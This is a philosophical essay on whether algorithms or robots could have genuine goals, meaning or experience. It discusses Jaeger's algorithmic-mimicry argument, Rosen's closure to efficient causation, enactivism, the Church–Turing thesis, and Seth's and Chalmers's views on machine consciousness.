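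Even if a robot had all of this organisation, it would remain an open question whether anything mattered to it. An electric fish that mistakes its own tail for prey wastes energy it needs, whereas a robot that fails a test by mistaking its reflection for another robot may lose nothing. Prescott and colleagues accept that adding a program for homeostasis would probably not satisfy enactivists, who require a machine that really maintains itself. They hope that building more complete robot selves will clarify what else, if anything, experience requires. Metzinger has argued against building any robot that might have experiences, because it could suffer.

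## Whether computation could be enough

Prescott and his colleagues leave open what a robot would need beyond a fuller sense of self. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that no algorithm can be an agent, even if it controls a robot. In his view, organisms and algorithms differ in how they get their goals, how their instructions relate to their material, and what kind of world they deal with.

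### Goals and self-manufacture

Jaeger's argument about goals has five steps.

1. An organism manufactures its own parts and assembles them.
2. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on doing so.
3. An algorithm gets its instructions, its objective and the computer it runs on from people.
4. An algorithm therefore always acts on somebody else's behalf.
5. General intelligence requires an agent to set its own goals, so no algorithm can have it.

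Jaeger thinks a goal requires neither cognition nor intention, and that a bacterium swimming towards food has one. The second step still faces Villalobos and Ward's objection that a process can keep itself going without aiming at anything. Self-manufacture also does not account for organisms that sacrifice themselves, though Jaeger explains most of these cases by the benefit to the organisms' relatives.

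For the fourth step, he cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which defines a software agent as a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. But a sheepdog works on behalf of a shepherd and still has goals of its own. Being written by people doesn't rule out a program having its own goals either, since our first goals came from evolution. A better reason is that nothing an ordinary program does keeps it in existence, as Barandiaran and Almendros said of language models. If this is what matters, the argument applies to the programs we have now but leaves open the case of a machine that did maintain itself.

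The fifth step depends on the definition of general intelligence. Jaeger lists seven requirements and says that algorithms can meet only three, namely reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He thinks they cannot set goals, use common sense, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know. He writes that a purely syntactic system has no double entendres. Language models now explain puns quite well, and GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for games it had never seen. Jaeger would call this mimicry, but he could say the same about anything a machine did, so the charge has to rest on how organisms and computers are built.

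### Code and material

Engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as separate as possible, which is why the same program can run on thousands of different laptops. Jaeger says organisms instead integrate the two as closely as possible. He thinks agency requires this integration and that a computer's architecture is "too flat" to allow it.

The genetic code is a good example of what he means. A gene specifies a protein in three-letter words, each standing for an amino acid. Certain enzymes match the words to the right amino acids, and the cell makes these enzymes by reading its genes with the same code. The cell therefore makes the equipment that interprets its instructions, whereas a laptop does not make the chip that runs its programs.

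But the separation is a matter of degree on both sides. The Venter Institute built a synthetic genome from a sequence in a computer file and put it into a bacterium of a different species. The genome needed a cell to do anything, but not the particular cell it came from.

Some machines, however, depend on their particular hardware. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) describes an experiment in which Garvie and colleagues used artificial evolution to design circuits for robots that steered by sight. The search varied the size of the transistors on a real chip and the connections between them. The resulting circuits controlled the robots, but worked much less well on another chip, or even on another part of the same one, because they relied on stray electrical effects specific to the patch of silicon where they evolved. The researchers also worked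 out circuits that seemed equivalent, but these did not produce the same behaviour.

Jaeger could accept this result, because he argues against algorithms, not everything artificial, and such a circuit does not run a program. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. But the circuits show that inseparable hardware is not enough for agency, since nothing was at stake for these robots. If close integration matters, it must be because an organism's activity maintains the material it needs, so the case for integration depends on the argument about goals.

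### Large and small worlds

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three actions and two states of the egg give six outcomes, such as losing all five good eggs or having an extra saucer to wash. Savage called this a small world, because the description of the problem contains everything that can happen. Real cooks live in a large world, where things can happen that the description leaves out, such as a guest being allergic to eggs.

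Jaeger's third argument is that an algorithm can exist only in a small world. Its world consists of its instructions, its computing environment and data in a suitable format, all of which are well defined. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm cannot change its way of framing things because it has only one frame.

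This argument seems to rest on a confusion between the format of an algorithm's data and the things that cause the data. A robot's camera delivers a grid of well-defined numbers, but nothing in the robot defines whether a dark patch in the grid is a hole or a shadow. The robot may have to move its head or prod the floor to find out. Human eyes also send the brain restricted signals, through about a million nerve fibres each, so if a fixed format were enough to make a world small, ours would be small too.

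Jaeger could reply that our signals mean something to us because we have needs, and that a robot's signals mean nothing to it because it has none. This may be true, but the argument would then depend on needs rather than on the size of the world. A hungry animal has needs even in the very small world of a bare cage, and a delivery robot has none even though its world is large.

### Whether anyone can formalise relevance

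In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues develop the argument about worlds into a theory of how organisms deal with the relevance problem. They compare relevance to evolutionary fitness because nothing is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. They think that organisms cope by constantly balancing competing strategies against one another, and that no algorithm can completely capture this process.

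Their main reason is that an organism's goals, actions and affordances (the opportunities for action that its surroundings offer) all shape one another. Suppose a girl learns to climb. A tree that used to be in her way is now a route to the apples at the top. Now that she can reach them, she begins to want them, so she practises climbing thinner branches. Nobody could have specified her goals first and then worked out which features of the tree were relevant, because her goals changed with what she could do.

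One difficulty is that Jaeger and colleagues describe this process as essentially Darwinian, and programs have simulated Darwinian evolution for decades. In some of these programs, two populations evolve together, so each keeps changing what counts as success for the other. Defenders of their view can answer that such programs only recombine possibilities their designers have supplied. In 2022 Jaeger, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman made a similar point, that nobody can list in advance all the uses of an engine block, which could also serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts.

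However, something can be impossible to list in full and still be possible to compute. Nobody can write down all the digits of π, but a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants. Likewise, a program can propose uses for an engine block without storing a list of them if it has a way to generate candidates and try them out. The impossibility of a complete list therefore leaves open whether a program could find every use a person could find.

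Even if no algorithm captures the process *completely*, a machine might still find what is relevant to it without reproducing every detail of how an organism does so. Bats and birds, for example, find food in different ways.

Jaeger and colleagues also make a simpler and more persuasive argument. They argue that an agent that wants nothing cannot find anything relevant to itself, so an algorithm "never even encounter[s]" the relevance problem. This agrees with the part of Dreyfus's position that still holds now that machines can win unfamiliar games. But the argument is about motivation, which they trace to precariousness, so whether a machine could encounter the problem depends on whether it could have something to lose.

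### Rosen's circle

Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate, emulate or mimic agency, but argues that this could never be real agency. He draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued from the 1950s onwards that organisms have a kind of organisation no machine can have.

Rosen started from Aristotle's notion of an efficient cause, which is whatever makes a thing, as a carpenter makes a table. A welding robot helps make cars, another factory made the robot, and somebody else built that factory. However far we follow this chain of makers, it leads away from the car. According to Rosen, the chain in a cell turns back on itself, because the cell makes everything in it that does the making. He called this closure to efficient causation. A cell can be closed in this sense and still need food from outside.

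He expressed the idea with three functions:

*f*(*a*) = *b*,  Φ(*b*) = *f*,  β(*f*) = Φ.

Here *a* is the food that enters the cell, and the enzymes, *f*, turn it into products, *b*. Enzymes wear out, so the cell needs machinery, Φ, that makes new enzymes from those products. This machinery also wears out, so something else, β, must replace it. β would then need a maker too, but Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions the products *b* can do the job of β, so each maker is itself made inside the cell.

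Rosen concluded that a Turing machine cannot fully simulate such a system, because a program has to start from something already given and each item in the system depends on the others. Some biologists have since proposed that autopoietic systems are a special case of Rosen's systems. If both claims were true, no program could fully simulate a cell that produces itself, and the 1974 grid model would leave something out.

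But computers can generally handle circular definitions. The equation *x* = 1 + *x*/2, for example, defines *x* partly in terms of itself. A program can start with 0 and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, giving 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which approaches the solution, 2. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate closure, though they allowed that life might have other properties that are harder to compute. Other researchers have represented Rosen's systems in several more computational formalisms. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie continued to defend Rosen's conclusion, and the dispute has become very technical.

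The circle also looks less mysterious when we consider time. A cell's enzymes this morning came from machinery that existed last night, and that machinery came from earlier enzymes. Nothing ever has to make itself. A simulation can follow the same order if it starts with a complete cell. Real cells also start complete, because they come from other cells.

A research blog's review of the 2024 paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, suggests a more modest reading of Rosen. He distinguished between simulating a system and modelling it. A simulation only has to reproduce what the system does, but a model must also reproduce the causal structure behind it. On this reading, a simulated cell might behave exactly like a real one, but a simulated enzyme would not make anything. The processor would look up one number and change another, and the processor itself would still come from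 a factory. This is true of any organism simulated on an ordinary computer, even if organisms do nothing uncomputable.

### What the Church–Turing thesis says

In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others tried to define what a person could work out by mechanically following rules. Their definitions were quite different, but mathematicians showed that any problem solvable under one was solvable under the others. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that any other adequate definition would cover the same problems. Nobody can prove it, because "mechanically following rules" is an informal idea, but nobody has found a counterexample.

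The thesis does not imply that a mind, or a cell, is a computer. That would require a much stronger claim about physics, for example that a Turing machine could simulate every physical process. Jaeger and colleagues add that even a perfect simulation would not show that the process was itself a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands agree, and give the example of the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that controls the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. An engineer can describe this with an equation and solve it on a computer, but the governor controls the engine without solving any equation.

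A computationalist can accept this distinction and still argue that a program could reproduce everything living things do. *Strange (mental) machines*, by Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, states the case for this view. An organism has to respond reliably to stay alive. If it responded arbitrarily each time it met the same situation in the same state, it would soon die. Reliable responses require consistent mechanisms, and algorithms are formal descriptions of consistent mechanisms. Anything that no algorithm could describe would therefore seem to be of little use for life.

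Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues also question the enactivist claim that a cell is adaptive because it evaluates whether it is drifting towards breakdown. If the evaluation is only a series of physical changes, a program could describe it, and it is unclear where meaning comes in. If something else must evaluate those changes, the result is an infinite regress. An enactivist would probably reply that the whole process of regulation is the evaluation, so nothing further has to inspect it. This avoids the regress but makes it harder to explain why the same process should lack meaning when a program carries it out.

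Yet neither paper concludes that minds are computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conjecture that organisms may exploit some physical process that no algorithm can describe, and that this might help explain agency. They think its contribution would have to be very small, because too much disruption would destroy the organism. They suggest radioactive decay as a possible example of such a process, and cite the evolved circuits as a case where a computable description is hard to imagine.

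The evidence for this conjecture is thin, as they partly acknowledge. The simplified circuits failed because the researchers had left out something important about the chip, but a more detailed simulation might include it. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about idealised physical systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. But Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that these proofs all rely on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, and nobody has shown that nature contains one. If organisms exploit radioactive decay, an engineer could give a robot the same uncomputable source of behaviour by connecting it to a Geiger counter, but this would bring the robot no closer to having purposes.

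Jaeger and his colleagues also point out that physical quantities may vary continuously, whereas a digital computer has to round them. A simulation of a particular rabbit would therefore gradually diverge from what that rabbit did. But a second rabbit that started in almost the same state would diverge from it too, because cells are noisy. To show that rounding matters, one would have to find something that rabbits in general do but no rounded simulation of a rabbit does.

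The blog review, by contrast, says that Jaeger and his colleagues have too narrow an idea of computation. It suggests that life is a form of hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond what any Turing machine could do. This keeps the word "computation" but concedes the substance of their claim, because every computer built so far can do only what a Turing machine can.

### Simulated storms and real repairs

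In 1980 the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He thought it was just as mistaken to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. The comparison applies well to the 1974 model of a cell, as Varela accepted.

Some simulations, however, are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated addition is an addition, and two programs that play chess against each other play a real game, whereas a simulated storm is not a storm. A program can also have physical effects if something connects it to the world, as when it controls a sprinkler that wets a lawn.

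A hypothetical robot on the Moon charges its battery from a solar panel. It measures the wear in its joints, melts lunar soil to print new gears, and uses its own arms to install them. When a memory board starts to fail, it copies its program onto a spare and swaps the boards. Like many planning robots, it uses a world model to simulate each repair before carrying it out.

| Represented in the program | Present in the robot |
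|---|---|
| An estimate of the battery's charge | The charge that drives the motors |
| A prediction of how fast a gear will wear | The gear, which may break sooner |
| A trial run of the repair | The repair |

If the program estimates the charge at 80% when only 5% is left, the robot soon stops. So although the robot's program contains simulations, its energy supply and repairs are real. The program is also a real controller rather than a simulation of one, just as the sprinkler's program really turns on the water. The comparison with the storm therefore gives no reason to deny that the robot regulates and repairs itself.

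It might still give a reason to deny that the robot is alive. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three senses of metabolism. In the weakest, a thing merely depends on energy, as every running program does. In a stronger sense, it has its own store of energy to use, as the Moon robot does. In the strongest, it also uses this energy to produce and maintain its own body through a complex set of exchanges. Boden thought the strongest sense excluded robots without a biochemistry. The Moon robot partly meets the strongest sense, but it cannot make memory boards, so it will stop for good when its spares run out.

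A larger system might make everything it needed. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from local materials, though it might need some parts, such as electronics, from Earth. If engineers eventually removed this dependence, the factory would make its own chips and the machines that make them. Everything in the factory that makes something else would then itself be made by the factory, as Rosen required. The factory's programs would run on chips that those programs helped to produce.

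Jaeger could object that people wrote the programs and chose self-repair as the objective. But this is another argument about origins, and a bacterium with a synthetic genome has a similar history. A better objection might be that the factory assembles finished parts, whereas a cell's molecules continually form and break down together. It isn't obvious why that difference would be what gives things value. The example does show that computation could never be enough by itself, because the factory's programs would maintain nothing if they ran in a basement on Earth. They would contribute to self-maintenance only together with furnaces, arms and sunlight, much as a genome contributes only together with the rest of a cell.

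### Whether meaning can make a difference

In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) raise a worry that would apply even to this factory. They agree with other enactivists that things matter to living beings because those beings' existence is precarious. But they doubt that the fact that things matter to a being can affect what it does if its present state and surroundings fully determine its next state.

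Suppose the Moon robot's battery falls to 9%, and a rule in its program makes it turn towards the sun. The charge, the rule and the motors completely explain the movement. The robot would turn in the same way whether or not a flat battery was bad for it. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a similar example, in which a soprano's high note shatters a glass but the meaning of the words she is singing has nothing to do with the glass breaking.

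An obvious reply is that if physics is deterministic, the argument counts equally against brains. In the published peer review of *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi accept this. They ask how an organism could actively bring about its own existence, as Jonas believed, if everything that happens were already determined. They conclude that nature must leave some things undetermined. They predict that if a simple organism had to pass through one of two identical slits, nobody could predict which it would choose on a given trial, however much they knew about the organism.

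One of the reviewers was not convinced that meaning needs indeterminacy, and could imagine an agent that cannot avoid acting as it does but still knows why it acts. Froese and Taguchi answered that such an agent would not really be acting, and compared it to a swimmer pushed about by waves. But the waves would carry the swimmer to the same place whatever she wanted, whereas the reviewer's agent acts because of what it wants and would have acted differently if it had wanted something else. This difference remains even if earlier events determined what the agent wants.

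Dretske's answer to the soprano case also points to a role for meaning in a deterministic world. When someone shouts "Fire!" in a theatre, sound waves, nerves and muscles explain each movement of the people who run out. But their nerves connect this sound with running because they learned what the word means. If the word had meant "lunch", they would have grown up with different connections, and the same sound would have produced a different result. Meaning can thus explain why a mechanism has its form, even if it exerts no force at the moment of action.

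This answer also distinguishes between two versions of the Moon robot. If an engineer set the threshold at 9%, the danger of a flat battery explains the robot's behaviour only because she was concerned about it. If the robot set its own threshold after nearly running out of power several times, the danger explains its behaviour through the robot's own history. Whether the danger also mattered to the robot is a further question, but determinism would not prevent the danger from making a difference.

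In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami propose a test for theories of purpose, which they call the Participation Criterion. It requires that behaviour directed towards an end be measurably different, in principle, from behaviour that is not. The difference must not be a bodily process that has a sufficient explanation of its own. They borrow the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If a process in Sid's brain is enough to produce the climb, they argue, his wanting to climb contributes nothing further. They propose that when meaning affects behaviour, the body's underlying activity becomes less predictable.

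Froese and colleagues call this speculative, and it would be hard to test, since tiredness and illness can also make the body's activity less predictable. A more basic problem is that Sid's wanting to climb the hill makes his behaviour easier to predict, at least for his friends. If his desire entered his brain only as noise, it would be unclear how the noise moved his legs uphill instead of down. And if a purpose needed indeterminacy, machines could have that too. Froese and Taguchi themselves say that indeterminacy would not be sufficient, in response to a reviewer who imagines an artificial agent that makes decisions with quantum models and understands nothing.

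Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands have a related worry about decisions. They draw on Turing's 1936 distinction between automatic machines, now called Turing machines, whose every step follows from their state, and choice machines, which sometimes stop and wait for an outside operator to choose. If every process in the brain is computable, they argue, nothing in it corresponds to the operator, and our experience of agency must be false. But this assumes that a real decision has to come from outside the mechanism. A woman who compares two job offers and takes the one nearer her mother has made a decision. It is hard to see how an operator inside her head, choosing independently of that comparison, would have made the decision more her own.

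### Life and experience

The arguments so far concern goals and meaning, but a machine could have both and still experience nothing. Some researchers think that experience in particular depends on life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends such a view under the name biological naturalism, which he takes from Searle. He argues that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its internal state. He thinks that emotions and moods are the experienced side of this regulation, and that all our other experiences are built on it. Like Jaeger, he emphasises that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. He considers consciousness in today's kind of AI unlikely, although he does not claim to have proved it impossible.

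Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. In 1995 David Chalmers defended a version of this idea with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until your whole brain consists of chips. Because each chip does what its neuron did, you go on talking and behaving as before. If your experience faded along the way, at some stage you would be seeing a dull pink and sincerely reporting a bright red, even though your reasoning was sound. Chalmers found it much more plausible that your experience would not change.

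Seth replies that we cannot assume such a chip is possible. Besides passing on signals, neurons consume energy, exchange chemicals with their neighbours and repair themselves, and all of this affects when they fire. A chip that responded exactly like a neuron in every circumstance might have to do these things too, in which case the surgeons would have replaced a living neuron with something very like a living neuron. This is a good objection to treating the thought experiment as a proof. It is weaker if small differences between chip and neuron don't matter, and the brain does tolerate a good deal of variation, since neurons die and change throughout life without our experience fading.

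Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only a machine that copies the organisation of a human brain in great detail, and language models and robot vacuum cleaners are organised quite differently. Seth's view does not exclude every artificial system. If life is what matters, a living system made by engineers might be a candidate, even if its behaviour were much less impressive than a chatbot's.

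In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to derive fourteen indicators for assessing actual machines. They consider a system that has more of these indicators a better candidate for being conscious. One indicator is agency, which a system has if it learns from feedback and pursues goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete. Another is embodiment, which a system has if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. Embodiment in this sense is close to O'Regan and Noë's mastery of sensorimotor contingencies.

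Fairly simple systems seem to come close to meeting the embodiment and agency indicators, Puppy for the first and the homeostatic agents for the second. Butlin and his colleagues do not regard any single indicator as proof. They also adopted functionalism as a working assumption, which affects what they count as having a body. Of three systems they examined for agency and embodiment, they thought a DeepMind agent that had only ever existed in a simulated world was the most likely to be embodied.

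An enactivist would object that nothing in that world could harm the agent. An indicator suited to the enactive approach would have to be based on whether a system produces its own parts and whether it acts when it is in danger of breaking down. To check the first, researchers would have to examine the machine itself and find out where its parts and power come from. The second is partly a matter of control, so they could look for evidence of it in the system's program and behaviour.
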